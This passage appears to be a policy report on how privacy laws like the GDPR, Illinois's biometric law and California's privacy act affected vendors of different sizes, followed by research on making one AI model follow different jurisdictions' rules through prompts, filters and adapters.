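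Two later events make coincidence less likely. In August 2020 the online advertising industry retired the first version of its standard for passing on visitors' consent, and sites that moved to the second version had to review their vendors. Vendor use fell by 7% between August and October, and the index rose by 24 points, from 162. In April 2021 the French regulator began to enforce new cookie rules. Vendor use fell by 3.6% within a four-week window, and the index rose by 5.9%. In both cases, small vendors lost more than large ones when regulation pushed sites to review their vendors.

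Vendors that lost market share did not necessarily go out of business. Between the first and last scans of 2018, 3,375 vendors disappeared from the data and 3,283 new ones appeared. Each group accounted for about 2% of links, and most of these vendors served a single site. A vendor that disappeared may have closed, left Europe or lost its only client in the sample. The data also contain no prices or revenues. Kargo, Verve, Drawbridge and Factual, most of them in mobile advertising, announced that they were leaving the EU. But the largest vendor to vanish completely in the first week had been on just 78 sites.

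*Privacy and Market Concentration*, the version published in *Management Science*, has the same main figures and the same caution about the end of the year.

### Profits, apps and investment

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, a 2022 working paper by Chen, Frey and Presidente, used company accounts from 61 countries and 34 industries to compare firms more and less exposed to European customers, before and after 2018. Exposed firms' profits fell by 8% and their sales by 2%. Small technology companies lost almost twice as much profit as the average, while large ones were relatively unaffected, which fits a fixed compliance cost.

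Demirer and three co-authors measured the cost more directly in *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production*, using seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider. After the GDPR, European firms stored 26% less data and did 15% less computing than comparable American firms. By the paper's estimate, firms behaved as if data had become 20% more expensive. Such a cost grows with the amount of data a firm uses, so it doesn't by itself protect large companies.

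The closest thing to a survival study is *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, in which Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. They concluded that the GDPR led about a third of the available apps to exit, and that the number of new apps fell by half in the following quarters. App exits don't measure company failures, because a developer can withdraw an app and stay in business, and some of the lost apps may have had hardly any users. The fall in new apps is perhaps the more serious finding for competition, because counts of failures miss products that were never launched.

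Johnson and colleagues also cite work by Jia, Jin and Wagman that links the GDPR to lower venture capital investment in European technology firms. Because that work compares Europe with other places, the drop it measures could partly reflect money that moved from European start-ups to American ones. Europe would still have lost investment in that case, but the worldwide loss would be smaller.

Together with the website data, these studies support the expectation that a strict law hurts small firms more than large ones. But they don't isolate the effect of differences between countries' laws. Small advertising vendors might have been hurt just as much if every country had adopted the GDPR on the same day.

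### Two sets of rights in one privacy policy

Divergence matters more for how companies complied. In spring 2018 Google and Facebook announced new privacy policies for users everywhere, and many commentators took this as proof that the EU could set rules for the world. Frankenreiter tested whether other American services did the same. Data handling is mostly hidden, so the study relies on companies' privacy policies, which are public and can be enforced by American regulators.

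The data cover 693 websites, 357 of them American services and 336 sites aimed at Germany or the UK. They include almost 70,000 copies of the sites' privacy policies, roughly one per site per week from late November 2017 to October 2019. Software measured how long each policy was, how much of its text was new, and how much of its vocabulary came from the GDPR. Since no group of websites was clearly beyond the law's reach, Frankenreiter compared the weeks around May 2018 with other periods, and the American policies with the European ones.

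American privacy policies grew by 16.7% between April and July 2018, from an average of 3,405 words to 3,973. European ones grew by almost 60%. A cleaner comparison uses 67 services that had separate policies for Americans and Europeans, which rules out differences between companies as an explanation. In 33 of the 67, the share of new text was at least five percentage points higher in the European policy.

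New text in a privacy policy does not always give users new rights. Pinterest showed everyone the same policy, but only users in the European Economic Area could see, correct or delete their data in the ways it described. A word count would show a change for Americans even though they gained no new rights.

Frankenreiter had coders read the April and October 2018 privacy policies of 246 randomly chosen sites and score each policy on nine GDPR requirements, such as telling people they can have their data deleted. The average score for European sites rose from 1.57 to 6.13. In October, American sites averaged 2.98 for their European users and 1.23 for their American ones. Of the 150 American sites, 52 met more than half the requirements for Europeans, and 10 did so for Americans.

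According to the article's abstract, most US online services treated the two groups differently, but the hand count is 58 of 150, or 39%. Most of the services that improved their policies after the GDPR did treat the groups differently. Many of the services that did not improve their policies had always treated both groups alike, giving little to either.

In May 2018, Amazon changed the policies on its European sites but not on its American one. WhatsApp did the same, although its owner, Facebook, had promised similar protections to everyone. Facebook itself asked Europeans to switch on facial recognition, but the feature was already on for many Americans. That default was part of the conduct behind Facebook's $5 billion settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission in 2019.

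Companies could also easily withdraw privacy rights they had extended worldwide. Under Airbnb's American policy in April 2018, users could ask the company to erase their personal information. By January 2019 the policy offered full deletion only "in certain jurisdictions". Carmakers that had invested in cleaner engines kept their plans after a rule lapsed, but a company can change a privacy policy quickly.

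### Which services gave Americans European rights

Frankenreiter tested the cost theory on the 70 American sites that had strengthened their policies. The theory predicts that smaller services, and services with a larger share of European users, are more likely to apply the strict rules to everyone.

The share of European users had no statistically significant effect on whether a site offered everyone the same stronger rights. Size did, but contrary to the prediction, larger sites were more likely to offer them. In the statistical model, an online shop with 10% European users has about a 24% chance of doing so at 22 million visits a month and about a 40% chance at 113 million.

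Dating and adult sites stood out even more. A dating site of the smaller size had an 81% chance of treating everyone alike. Telling Europeans from Americans is probably no more expensive for such a site than for a shop. But its customers have more to lose if their data leaks, so it can win business by promising privacy, which would make its compliance voluntary. Frankenreiter suggests that the large services had other reasons, either because people worry more about how powerful companies handle their data or because those companies hoped to persuade American lawmakers that a new law was unnecessary.

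Seventy sites is a small sample for regressions with this many variables, and these explanations are guesses consistent with the data. The study can also miss changes that never appear in a privacy policy, such as a change in the number of vendors on a site. The evidence on vendor numbers is mixed. Peukert and co-authors, whose work both Frankenreiter and Johnson and colleagues discuss, found that sites also cut vendors for American visitors, at least at first.

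Johnson and colleagues ran one scan in August 2018 from both France and the United States. Compared with the French scan from before the deadline, sites had 0.9 fewer vendors for a French visitor and 0.5 more for an American one. The gap was widest, at almost 3.6 vendors, on sites with mostly non-European audiences. Any early benefit to Americans seems to have disappeared within three months. Varying a site by region at this late stage takes little work, since the site only has to load a different list of vendors depending on where the visitor is.

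### Cookie banners seen from ten countries

The cookie banner is the most visible result of European privacy law. An older EU law, the ePrivacy Directive, requires consent for cookies that a site doesn't strictly need, and the GDPR raised the standard for what counts as consent. Researchers can load the same site from several countries and check where the banner appears.

Van Eijk, Asghari, Winter and Narayanan studied cookie notices in 2019 on 1,500 European, American and Canadian sites, visiting them from 18 countries. The ending of a site's address, such as .de or .fr, predicted a lot about its cookie notices, while the visitor's location mattered little. This suggests that each site follows one set of rules for everyone, usually those of its home audience. The .com sites were an exception and treated visitors from inside and outside the EU differently.

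Yu, Yin and Zimmeck (2026) examined this exception in *Global Web, Local Privacy?* In January 2025 they visited 525 of the world's most popular sites, all .com addresses, from servers in ten countries. They also visited 525 popular local sites in each country except the US, where the global list doubled as the local one. For one minute per site, their program recorded which advertising, analytics and social media companies the site contacted. It also took a screenshot, which the researchers checked by eye for a banner. The comparison uses the 420 global sites they could reach from all ten countries.

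| Where the site showed a banner | Sites | Share of 420 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten countries | 119 | 28% |
| Exactly two countries (Germany and Spain in 68 cases) | 72 | 17% |
| Exactly three countries (Germany, Spain and one other in 39 cases) | 40 | 10% |
| One country, or four to nine | 92 | 22% |
| Nowhere | 97 | 23% |

About 73% of the global sites showed a banner in Germany and Spain, the only EU countries in the study, compared with 37% to 46% in the other eight countries. Yu and colleagues interpret the 28% as a moderate Brussels effect. However, a site that shows a banner everywhere may not be applying the strictest standard everywhere, because the same banner can work differently in different places.

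The researchers compared what happened on 36 sites when they accepted cookies and when they ignored the banner. Ignoring it reduced contacts with tracking companies by 48.5% in Germany but only 21.1% in California, where the law lets sites track people until they object. So a site can show Americans the European notice and still track them before they agree.

Tracking differed more sharply than the banners did. When nobody touched the banner, the global sites contacted an average of 4.8 trackers per visit from the two EU countries and 9.7 from the others. Visits from California averaged 11.7. Yu and colleagues call this a "Brussels shield" because EU law protects people in Europe but does little for people elsewhere, even when they use the same websites. This is the visible result of configuring sites by jurisdiction, and it fits what Frankenreiter found in privacy policies almost seven years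 earlier.

### How much enforcement explains

Yu and colleagues think enforcement is the main reason for this pattern. By March 2026, European regulators had issued 833 fines for processing data without a sufficient legal basis, totalling just over €3 billion. South Korea's law also requires consent before tracking, but its regulators have concentrated on a few large cases. Three quarters of popular South Korean sites contacted at least one tracker, and only 1.8% showed a banner. Brazil modelled its law on the GDPR but has mostly punished data breaches, and global sites tracked Brazilian visitors far more than German ones.

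This evidence is limited because the only countries with strong enforcement in the sample, Germany and Spain, share the same laws. Nobody can separate the effect of the fines from that of the rules themselves or of anything else the two countries have in common. Among the other eight, stronger enforcement doesn't consistently go with less tracking. The researchers class enforcement as medium in Australia and California and low in India, Singapore and South Africa, yet the global sites tracked visitors from Australia and California the most. Those two let companies track people by default, so what a law requires seems to matter as well as how hard regulators enforce it.

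Europe's experience in 2018 also supports the enforcement argument. Sites cut vendors when they expected enforcement and added them back when no fines were issued. Many never fully complied. Studies from that time found that most sites asking for consent used designs that in effect required people to opt out, and that sites often contacted vendors before the visitor had clicked anything.

### Consent software

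Most websites buy their banners from suppliers of consent software, also known as consent management platforms. These companies sell a ready-made notice, record visitors' choices and pass them on to advertisers. In Johnson and colleagues' sample, the share of sites with this kind of privacy software rose from 9.5% before the deadline to 17.1% in December 2018. One supplier, OneTrust, appeared in 990 (23.6%) of the 4,200 visits that Yu and colleagues made to the global sites. The two samples differ too much to calculate a growth rate from them.

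The researchers detected OneTrust from requests to its geolocation address, which presumably works out where the visitor is so that the banner can adapt. The supplier locates visitors, tracks the rules in each country, and sells this service to thousands of sites. In the cost formula, this turns most of a website's fixed compliance cost into a subscription, and the supplier takes on the work of adding jurisdictions. A company that could never build ten configurations itself could then afford them. A small AI vendor might buy age checks or output filters in the same way, if suppliers offer versions that follow each state's law.

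A site that buys compliance depends on its supplier's default settings. Yu and colleagues cite research that a few platforms dominate the business and have spread confusing designs that push people to accept everything. Concentration can therefore shift to the companies that sell compliance. Johnson and colleagues recorded a 56% rise in the concentration index among privacy-compliance vendors by the end of 2018, but this is weak evidence because their database listed only three such vendors and they found 17 more related addresses by hand.

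The advertising industry's shared consent standard did not put vendors on equal terms either. The industry published it just before the deadline, and Google and Facebook did not join in 2018. Websites had to send each of them a separate signal, so they took more work to use than vendors that had joined. Sites kept them anyway, as the head-to-head results show.

### Large firms chose the single standard more often

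The privacy policies show the reverse of the pattern in the cost model, where the small vendor builds one strict version and the large one configures. This may be because configuring was too cheap for size to matter. A sentence that limits deletion rights to Europeans costs almost nothing to write, and a company that handles deletion requests by hand can ask where a person lives. If a second version has a fixed cost of a few thousand dollars instead of the $830,000 in the invented example, even a small vendor saves money by configuring, and any firm that treats everyone alike does so for a reason other than saving money.

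The sample also leaves out small start-ups, the companies people worry about most. It consists of some of the most visited websites in the US, Germany and the UK, and about three quarters of those in the American size test had more than 22 million visits a month. A start-up with a few thousand customers might behave differently.

Small companies could also do little or nothing and hope that no regulator noticed, an option the model leaves out. Of the 357 American policies, 133 gained no new text between April and July 2018. Some of these belonged to services with a separate European policy, like Amazon, and others to companies that the law may not have covered. But regulators were short of staff and years away from their first large fines against websites, so a small firm could ignore the GDPR at fairly low risk and with almost no compliance cost until someone complained.

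## US state privacy laws, from Illinois to California

US privacy law resembles what AI vendors face more closely than the GDPR does, because many states have written their own rules and Congress has not replaced them. Congress came close in 2022, when a House committee approved a national privacy law by 53 votes to 2. The bill would have overridden stricter state laws, and Speaker Nancy Pelosi blocked it after California's governor and privacy regulators objected, as Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues (2024) recount in *Measuring Compliance with the California Consumer Privacy Act Over Space and Time*. Experts considered a federal law highly unlikely in 2026, according to Quinlan (2026) in *Federal privacy law highly unlikely in 2026*.

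### Twenty-four similar laws

The number of states with a general privacy law rose from 20 to 24 in 2026, according to American Legal Blogger's *U.S. State Privacy Law Landscape Expands to 24 States* (2026). The four new laws take effect in January 2027 (Louisiana and Oklahoma), May 2027 (Alabama) and January 2028 (Vermont), according to Venable's *2026 Mid-Year State Privacy Law Update* (2026). Some counts leave out Florida, whose law covers only companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue.

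*The State of Privacy* (Johnson 2026), a report for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, compares 21 of the state privacy laws. Nineteen share one definition of personal data. All 21 let people see, move and delete the data a company holds about them, and all but Iowa's and Utah's let people correct it. The laws differ more on universal opt-outs, which let a person refuse all covered data transfers at once. Twelve states require companies to accept them. *Understanding the Patchwork of U.S. State Consumer Privacy Laws*, by the law professor Daniel Solove (2026), also finds that the laws have more in common than not, and that most aim to exempt small businesses.

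The remaining differences can be hard to spot. For example, JD Supra's *A New Era of Comprehensive Privacy Laws* notes that the right to see one's data may, in one state, cover only what the person gave the company directly. A company can handle that by giving everyone the fuller access. In the cost formula, r is therefore probably high for these laws, though someone still has to read all 24 to find the differences.

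### Illinois and the right to sue

Illinois isn't one of the 24. Its Biometric Information Privacy Act of 2008 covers only data such as fingerprints and scans of face geometry, and requires a company to get a person's written, informed consent before collecting it. The law stands out because people can sue companies themselves and claim $1,000 for each negligent violation and $5,000 for each intentional or reckless one.

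In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court held that people could sue over a technical violation without showing harm. There were around 300 lawsuits that year, according to ITIF's *The Looming Cost of a Patchwork of State Privacy Laws*, and several large settlements followed in 2021. Facebook paid $650 million over face recognition in photo tagging, and almost 1.6 million Illinois residents were due at least $345 each. ADP, which supplied fingerprint scanners to employers, paid $25 million. Walmart paid $10 million over palm scanners that workers could use instead of typing a PIN, and it stopped using the scanners in Illinois.

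Vendors had begun to withhold features before then. In January 2018 Google's Arts & Culture app became very popular for matching users' selfies to paintings, but the feature didn't work in Illinois or Texas. Google confirmed the block but declined to explain it, according to Identity Week's *Google blocks face match in states with biometric laws*. The app asked users for consent. Proskauer's *Google App Disables Art Selfie Biometric Comparison Tool in Illinois and Texas* (2018) concluded that the app met at least some of the legal requirements, and pointed to the many Illinois lawsuits over the previous year.

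Google's Art Selfie feature did seem to work in Washington, which also has a biometric law, according to Hyperallergic's *Why Google's Art Selfie App Doesn't Work in Texas and Illinois*. Washington's law excludes data generated from photographs, which is probably why. The risk of private lawsuits doesn't explain why the feature was unavailable in Texas, because only the state's attorney general can sue under its biometric law. Such suits are still a serious threat, and Meta settled one with Texas for $1.4 billion in 2024.

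Nest sold its home cameras in Illinois with face recognition switched off. Sony went further with Aibo, a robot dog that went on sale in the United States in 2018 for $2,900 and uses a camera to recognise members of the household. Sony barred Illinois residents from buying or using it, according to a company statement reproduced in Packet Storm's *Aibo's dark side*. Clearview AI, a start-up that built a face-search tool from internet photos, said in 2020 that it would cancel all its Illinois accounts. In a 2022 settlement with the American Civil Liberties Union, it also agreed to stop selling its database to most private companies nationwide. A state law changed Clearview's product across the country through this settlement, not because keeping two versions cost too much.

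These examples are well documented, but nobody can count the products that small companies decided not to build because of Illinois's privacy law.

### Why damages per person favour geoblocking

Suppose a vendor makes a profit of $5 a year on each Illinois user of a face-matching feature. If it loses a case over faulty consent, it owes at least $1,000 per user. Ignoring legal fees, the feature is worth keeping only while

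probability of losing in a given year × $1,000 < $5

so the vendor should switch it off once that probability passes half of one percent. The number of users cancels out. A vendor with a thousand users in Illinois and one with ten million reach the same answer, whereas a fixed compliance cost would weigh far more on the smaller of the two. Geoblocking costs little in comparison, since Illinois has under 4% of the US population.

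Potential damages were higher for products that scan the same person repeatedly. In a 2023 case against the restaurant chain White Castle, the Illinois Supreme Court held that every scan without consent was a separate violation. An employee who clocked in and out by fingerprint on 250 days would have 500 violations a year, or up to $500,000 in damages. The legislature amended the law in August 2024 so that each person can recover only once for repeated scans of the same kind. The amendment removed the largest potential damages, but the incentive to geoblock remains because the $5 example above already assumes one payment per person.

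Getting proper consent would lower the chance of losing a lawsuit, and that may be enough for a fingerprint clock. But a doorbell camera also records passers-by who never agreed to anything, and an AI model that identifies people in photographs users upload would have the same problem.

A start-up may be more willing to risk a lawsuit because it can't pay more than it owns, but a single lost case could close it. ITIF argues that class actions threaten the viability of smaller businesses, but its examples of companies that paid are Facebook, ADP and Walmart, which could all afford to.

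### California's thresholds

The California Consumer Privacy Act has applied since January 2020, and amendments that voters approved later that year strengthened it from January 2023. People can tell a company to stop selling their personal data or sharing it with others. The law covers a for-profit company doing business in California if it meets any one of three tests:

- annual revenue above $25 million, a figure that the state raised to $26.625 million in January 2025 to reflect inflation
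- buying, selling or sharing the personal data of at least 100,000 Californians or households a year (50,000 before 2023)
- earning at least half its revenue from selling or sharing Californians' data

The second test can cover small companies. A free website that shares visitors' data with advertisers reaches 100,000 in a year if it has 274 new Californian visitors a day. A business with $20 million in subscription revenue that keeps its customers' data to itself would not be covered. Tennessee and Utah treat revenue as an additional condition, so a company below their revenue thresholds is exempt however much data it handles. Texas, Nebraska and Minnesota exempt small businesses as defined by the federal Small Business Administration. A small vendor's N in the cost formula is therefore lower than the total of 24 laws implies, but the vendor has to check each state's test to find it.

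### Nationwide links, Californian rights

Companies that meet the thresholds can offer the rights in California's law to everyone or only to Californians. Microsoft promised in November 2019 to extend the law's core rights to customers throughout the United States. To see what companies generally did, Tran and colleagues looked for the home-page link that the law requires, typically labelled "Do Not Sell or Share My Personal Information".

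The researchers chose 1,016 popular websites from 80 categories and visited them twice a month from January to July 2023. Their connections appeared to come from California, Virginia, Colorado, Illinois and, from February, Utah. Illinois had no general privacy law, and Utah's did not take effect until the end of the year. They found the link in at least one state on 581 sites.

| Where the opt-out link appeared | Sites | Share of 581 |
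|---|---|---|
| All five states | 453 | 78.0% |
| California and Virginia | 55 | 9.5% |
| California, Virginia and Colorado | 25 | 4.3% |
| California, Virginia, Colorado and Utah | 13 | 2.2% |
| California only | 9 | 1.5% |
| Other combinations | 26 | 4.5% |

Most sites did not configure the link by state. This is a much stronger California effect than anything the European studies found for the GDPR, but a site that shows the link may not honour requests from every state. Walmart showed visitors in Illinois a privacy link too, but those who clicked it and chose Illinois were told that further requests were "not available in your state of residence" and that Walmart was campaigning for a national law. The telecoms company Lumen let Californians opt out of the selling and sharing of their data, but let Virginians opt out only of selling and targeted advertising. The researchers didn't test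 how many of the 453 sites would have honoured a request from Illinois, so 78% is best read as an upper limit.

The pattern makes sense if websites have trouble telling which state a visitor is in, as Frankenreiter, who also co-wrote this study, had suggested. Showing everyone the link avoids hiding it from a Californian by mistake, and the site can ask visitors where they live after they click.

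The effect of company size is less clear. Among sites that the law very probably covered, 349 of 496 (70%) showed Californians the link. So did 190 of 360 for-profit sites with revenue below $25 million (53%), though many of these may not have been required to. Some may have met the data test, and others may have got the link from a template or a consent-software supplier. The link was rare outside the most popular sites. *Two Steps Forward and One Step Back* (2023) reports that an earlier study by Van Nortwick and Wilson found it on only about 2% of almost 500,000 websites, although many of them were probably too small for the law to cover.

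Many companies didn't comply. Of the 147 sites that the law very probably covered but that had no opt-out link, only 43 stated they did not sell personal data. Another 41 did not mention the law or the right to opt out anywhere the researchers could find.

### The privacy policies of AI vendors

*A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (Tao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) examines how AI vendors write privacy policies for different jurisdictions. It covers 74 versions of privacy policies and 115 supplemental documents from 11 vendors in the US, France, China, Canada and Israel. The oldest policy dates from February 2021, and the collection ends in August 2025. For Google and Meta, it includes only AI-specific documents because their main policies cover the whole company.

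The vendors adapted their documents to regions in three ways:

- a separate policy for a region, such as OpenAI's Europe Privacy Policy
- a section for one region within the general policy, such as Anthropic's disclosures for residents of Brazil
- a separate supplemental document, such as Meta's AI terms of service for the UK

All three are late forks, and the supplement is probably the cheapest to maintain because the vendor can revise it without changing the main policy. xAI moved its European rights provisions into an addendum in February 2025.

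Vendors tended to move towards a single text for all American states. OpenAI renamed its "California privacy rights" section "Additional U.S. State Disclosures" and replaced references to the Californian law with "local law". xAI made a similar change, and Mistral, the French vendor, wrote a general definition that covers both the Californian law and the GDPR. One passage can then serve 24 states, and the vendor doesn't have to rewrite it whenever another state passes a law. The wording is vaguer, though, and a reader in Ohio can't tell from "local law" whether they have any rights.

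Meta's AI terms tell users not to upload images that include residents of Illinois or Texas unless they are legally authorised to consent on those residents' behalf. Meta was the only one of the 11 vendors to mention Illinois. Leaving the feature on and making users responsible for consent is cheaper than geoblocking, but a court might not accept it.

Vendors also seem to copy each other. Tao and colleagues found that xAI's and Alibaba's clauses on user feedback closely resembled Anthropic's. Borrowing a competitor's wording would lower a start-up's fixed cost of writing a policy, but the borrowed text may not describe what its own product does.

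The researchers kept only vendors with wide international use, so the sample provides little evidence about small vendors. As in Frankenreiter's study, the documents can't show how vendors actually handle people's data.

### ITIF's trillion-dollar forecast

The best-known figure for the cost of the patchwork is a January 2022 ITIF forecast that if all 50 states passed their own privacy laws, the laws would cost out-of-state businesses $98 billion to $112 billion a year, or more than $1 trillion over ten years.

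ITIF counted the privacy restrictions in each state's laws from 2003 to 2021 and added a fraction of those in other states. It multiplied the result by a measure of how heavily each industry relies on software, then compared that score with industry profits. Each additional restriction was associated with 0.39% lower profits. California's law contained ten restrictions, so ITIF multiplied 3.9% by the $1.19 trillion in profits of the state's private industries and estimated a reduction of about $46 billion a year.

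Extending that result to 50 states takes several assumptions. ITIF gave every restriction the same weight and assumed that states would adopt privacy laws as fast as they had adopted data breach laws. It gave Virginia's law the same strictness score as California's, although Tran and colleagues describe Virginia's as much weaker. It had no data on trade between states, so it did not observe the out-of-state costs that make up the headline figure. California's law took effect in the first year of the pandemic, and the model's adjustment for national shocks would not account for anything that hit California harder than other states.

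ITIF considers its estimate of $46 billion a year credible because a 2019 report for California's attorney general put the cost at up to $55 billion. But that report estimated the initial cost of complying.

A single federal law wouldn't remove all these costs. ITIF forecast a total of $239 billion a year once all 50 states had laws, and in 2019 it had estimated that one strict federal law would cost about $122 billion. The estimates used different methods, but together they suggest that roughly half the total comes from the strictness of the rules rather than their number. About 85% of the 2019 figure was value lost from having less data and less effective advertising, which grows with a company's business and isn't a fixed cost.

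ITIF campaigns for a federal law that would override state laws. As of 2026, its *Our Supporters* page lists Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Walmart and Anthropic among donors of more than $10,000 in the past fiscal year. These companies would gain from the policy that the estimate supports, though that doesn't make the estimate wrong, and the list may have been different in 2022.

The forecast also assigns $20 billion to $23 billion of the out-of-state costs to businesses with fewer than 50 employees. ITIF assumed that small businesses bear the costs in proportion to their share of payroll, so the estimate can't show whether a patchwork of state laws hurts small companies more than large ones.

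## Experiments in making one model follow different rules

Companies complied with the privacy laws by varying documents, opt-out links and features by location. A chatbot vendor may also have to vary the answers, for example if one state forbids chatbots to discuss betting with minors and its neighbour allows it. To serve both states with one model, the vendor needs software that identifies which rules apply to each user and a model that follows them. Researchers have tested both abilities, mostly on small models.

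A vendor can put a jurisdiction's rule in the system prompt, in a filter around the model, in a small set of extra weights, or in a separately trained version of the model. In general, the later in development the versions for different jurisdictions split, the less the vendor has to redo when a law changes.

### Rules written into the system prompt

A vendor can write a separate system prompt for each jurisdiction and send the model the right one with each request. If a law changes, the vendor edits that prompt and repeats its tests. This works only if the model obeys the prompt.

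Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MOSAIC*, tested this on Llama-3.1-8B, a small open-weight model from Meta. They collected 2,500 requests about addiction, alcohol, betting, horror and sex, which chatbots normally answer but which may be unsuitable for minors. They then listed the forbidden topics in the system prompt. The model refused 76.7% of the forbidden requests when one topic was off limits, but only 44.5% when four were. It also refused 10% to 14% of requests it should have answered. A vendor that listed every state's rules in one long prompt would probably see a similar drop in correct refusals.

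In *Controllable Safety Alignment*, Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024) trained models to follow safety configs, which describe in ordinary language what a model may and may not produce. The models learned to follow configs in general, so that a new rule would need no new training. One config, for a game developer, allows blood and dead bodies but no severed limbs.

They started with about 39,700 prompts, some safe and some risky, and sorted the risks into eight categories such as violence and privacy violations. Allowing or forbidding each category gives 2⁸ = 256 combinations, and they wrote each one with ten templates, which made 2,560 configs. For each pairing of a prompt and a config, they generated several answers and gave each one penalty points: a few for each allowed risk, more for not answering the question, and the most for each forbidden risk. They then paired an answer free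 of forbidden risks with one that had more points. They trained the model on about 122,000 such pairs, first to copy the better answer and then to prefer it to the worse one.

To score a model, Zhang and colleagues rate how helpful each answer is, from 0 to 1, and multiply the rating by +1 if the config allows the content or −1 if it doesn't. The score is the average:

score = average of (helpfulness × ±1)

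If a model gives one allowed answer rated 0.8, one refusal and one forbidden answer rated 0.6, it scores (0.8 + 0 − 0.6) / 3, or about 0.07, compared with zero for a model that refuses everything.

The results below are for the version of Llama-3.1-8B that Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The new configs involve weapons, drugs and sexual content, three risk categories that Zhang and colleagues kept out of training.

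| Method | Score, familiar configs | Answers with forbidden content | Score, new configs | Answers with forbidden content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Config in the prompt | 0.182 | 2.0% | 0.091 | 2.9% |
| Config and five examples in the prompt | 0.217 | 1.8% | 0.141 | 3.0% |
| Trained to follow configs | 0.408 | 5.2% | 0.293 | 8.0% |
| Trained, with a filter added | 0.368 | 3.0% | 0.274 | 4.0% |

Prompting with examples alone was not enough. The gains levelled off at around 15 examples, and the prompts made OpenAI's GPT-4o mini perform worse. Its score fell from 0.281 to 0.251 with the config in the prompt, and to 0.222 with both the config and five examples.

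The trained model scored higher even though it gave more forbidden answers, because it also gave more than twice as many helpful, permitted ones (52.0% of responses instead of 23.7%). The score lets a good answer to one user make up for a forbidden answer to another, which a regulator would not accept. A vendor that mainly fears fines might prefer the untrained model with a config in its prompt, although customers would find it less useful.

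The model also followed rules less well when it had not seen them in training. A vendor could write a config for a new law the same day, but should expect more violations than under the old rules until it retrains the model.

Zhang and colleagues also had people grade the trained model on 200 prompts written by specialists. One scenario was a book publisher in Arab and Islamic regions that does not allow alcohol in its books. When asked for a story about someone who opens a bar, the trained model wrote about a bar that serves juice, coffee and tea. Across the 200 prompts, 77.0% of its answers were helpful and permitted, and 8.0% contained something forbidden. The model did worst on requests that the config allowed only in part.

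They advise vendors to review each config and never let end users supply one, because a user in a strict state could otherwise paste in a lenient state's rules.

### Filters that take the policy as text

Older output filters detect only the categories they were trained on, so to add a rule the vendor has to label new examples and retrain the filter. Newer filters take the policy as text along with the message, so the vendor only has to rewrite that text when a law changes.

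In October 2025 OpenAI published two such filters with open weights. Its *gpt-oss-safeguard technical report* (2025) recommends using them to classify content against a supplied policy, not to chat with users. According to TechInformed, they build on a tool that OpenAI had used internally. They did better than GPT-5 on an internal test with several policies. But classifiers trained on large labelled datasets can still do better on some complex risks, and the filters may be too slow or expensive to check every message.

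A small vendor that builds on another firm's model could run one of these free filters alongside it. The smaller of OpenAI's two filters fits on a graphics card with 16 gigabytes of memory.

Other filters make it easier to switch policies. With *OpenGuardrails* (2025), each request can include its own list of forbidden categories and a strictness setting between 0 and 1, so a request from Utah could use Utah's settings. Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) report in *DynaGuard* that their filters applied user-written policies nearly as well as frontier reasoning models, in a fraction of the time.

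Checking several rules can multiply the work. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) needed ten calls per post, one for each type of harm, to apply the social network Bluesky's policy with one such filter. This expense grows with sales. *AdaGuard* (2026) is designed to limit it by writing out its reasoning only for policies that look hard to apply. *Jev-Guard* (Hu, Jing and colleagues, 2026) first searches a tree of policies, including legal ones, for the one that applies, and then checks the content against that policy only.

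*LPG* (2026) warns that filters that reason freely tend to skim the policy and fall back on safety habits learned in training. This would matter most for a state law with an unusual definition, because the filter might enforce the usual one.

A filter can block an unlawful answer but can't replace it with a lawful one. When Zhang and colleagues used their trained model as its own filter, forbidden answers fell from 5.2% to 3.0% of responses, but helpful, permitted answers also fell, from 52.0% to 45.5%.

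### Adapters, and a network that writes them

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that a vendor trains without changing the main model. The usual method, LoRA (low-rank adaptation), represents the change to a large table of weights as the product of two much smaller tables. The adapters that Peng and colleagues trained for comparison on Llama-3.1-8B had 33.6 million weights, about 0.4% as many as the model. A vendor could keep one adapter per jurisdiction, load the right one for each user, and retrain only the affected adapter if a law changed.

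Adapters were far more reliable than prompts in these tests. With an adapter trained on the forbidden topics, the model refused at least 98% of forbidden requests, whether the rules covered one topic or four. Peng and colleagues' own method is even smaller than an adapter. It learns up to five vectors for each rule and places them before the user's message. A vendor can add a rule by learning new vectors without changing the old ones. With five vectors per rule, the refusal rate was at least 99.8%.

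If users in one state sent 100,000 requests that its law forbids the model to answer, a model with one rule in force would answer 23,300 of them with the rule only in the system prompt and 200 with the learned vectors. Answering 200 might satisfy a law that requires reasonable precautions, but it could still be expensive under a law like Illinois's biometric law, which sets damages per person. Peng and colleagues did not test their method against any statute.

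In July 2026 Pathmanathan and Huang (2026), in *Compliance2LoRA*, proposed replacing the collection of adapters with a network that generates them. They start from the problem that a vendor with n policies might need a version for every subset, which is 2ⁿ versions. Their method works in four steps:

1. A frozen model turns the text of each policy into a list of numbers.
2. A small trainable network combines these lists into one and ignores any policy that the vendor has switched off.
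3. A second network turns the result into the weights of an adapter.
4. The vendor adds the adapter to the main model, which stays frozen.

The training data came from giving the main model harmful prompts under four conditions: with no policy, only the relevant policy, all policies, and all except the relevant one. The prompts came from Star-41K, a safety dataset labelled by type of harm. The network learned to produce an adapter that makes the model respond as it had under each condition, without the policy text in the prompt. The experiments used two small reasoning models from the DeepSeek R1 family, with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters.

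The table gives the share of safe answers to Star-41K prompts kept out of training, with every policy switched on. Llama Guard, a safety filter from Meta, judged the answers. The table also gives the larger model's average number of tokens, the word fragments that models process, per answer.

| Method | Safe answers, 1.5B model | Safe answers, 7B model | Versions needed for n policies | Tokens per answer |
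|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified model | 70.8% | 80.0% | – | – |
| All policies in the prompt | 87.5% | 93.6% | 1 | 2,082 |
| Separate fine-tuning | 84.5% | 97.0% | 2ⁿ | 633 |
| Compliance2LoRA | 90.1% | 97.6% | 1 | 577 |

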